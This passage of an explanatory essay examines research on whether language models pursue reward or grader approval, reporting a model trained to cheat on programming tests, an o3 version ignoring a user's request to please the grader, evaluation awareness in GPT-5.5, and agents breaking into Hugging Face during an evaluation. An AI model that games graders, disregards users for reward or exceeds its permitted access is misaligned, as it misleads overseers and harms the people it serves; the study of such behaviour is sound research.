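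How a model is trained also matters. Højmark and colleagues compared the openly available model gpt-oss-120b with a version that had learned to cheat on programming tests. When the original model believed that the grader preferred a behaviour, it shifted towards that behaviour by 33 percentage points on average, while the cheating version shifted by 86. The cheating version's training had not included the tasks used in this comparison, so learning to cheat on one kind of test seems to have strengthened a more general tendency to follow the grader's preferences.

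These findings come closest, of those discussed here, to agency beyond what any single task needs. The models had to represent a grader, work out what it would reward and sometimes put that ahead of a promise. No prompt told them to side with the grader. But reinforcement learning had rewarded them for satisfying graders throughout training, so it isn't surprising that it strengthened a motive to satisfy graders directly. The models may have got the idea from text about AIs that chase reward, and they got the particular beliefs from the invented documents.

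The results count against the view that reward isn't among a model's motives, but they don't settle the question Turner raised. He defines a "reward optimiser" as a model that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. The promise test didn't make models choose between the two, because a model had to complete the task to get the reward it expected. A late version of o3 went further in one example, which the researchers picked for illustration. A user asked for an odd number, but the model saw that the grader rewarded even ones and disregarded the request. Models may also recognise such a test. GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between a grader and a user as a test and sided with the user.

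Something similar may have happened outside a controlled experiment. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

A model may want a good score on many tasks, but that desire may last only as long as the current task. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both a model that wants approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to avoid modification or gain influence later. Both adjust to the grader whenever they think one is present, so either would produce the gap between 87 and 9 per cent. Their behaviour should differ when no grader is watching, or when the grader's verdict can no longer affect anything the model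 cares about. A model with a lasting goal would then have a reason to change its behaviour, but it is unclear what a model that only wants approval would do.
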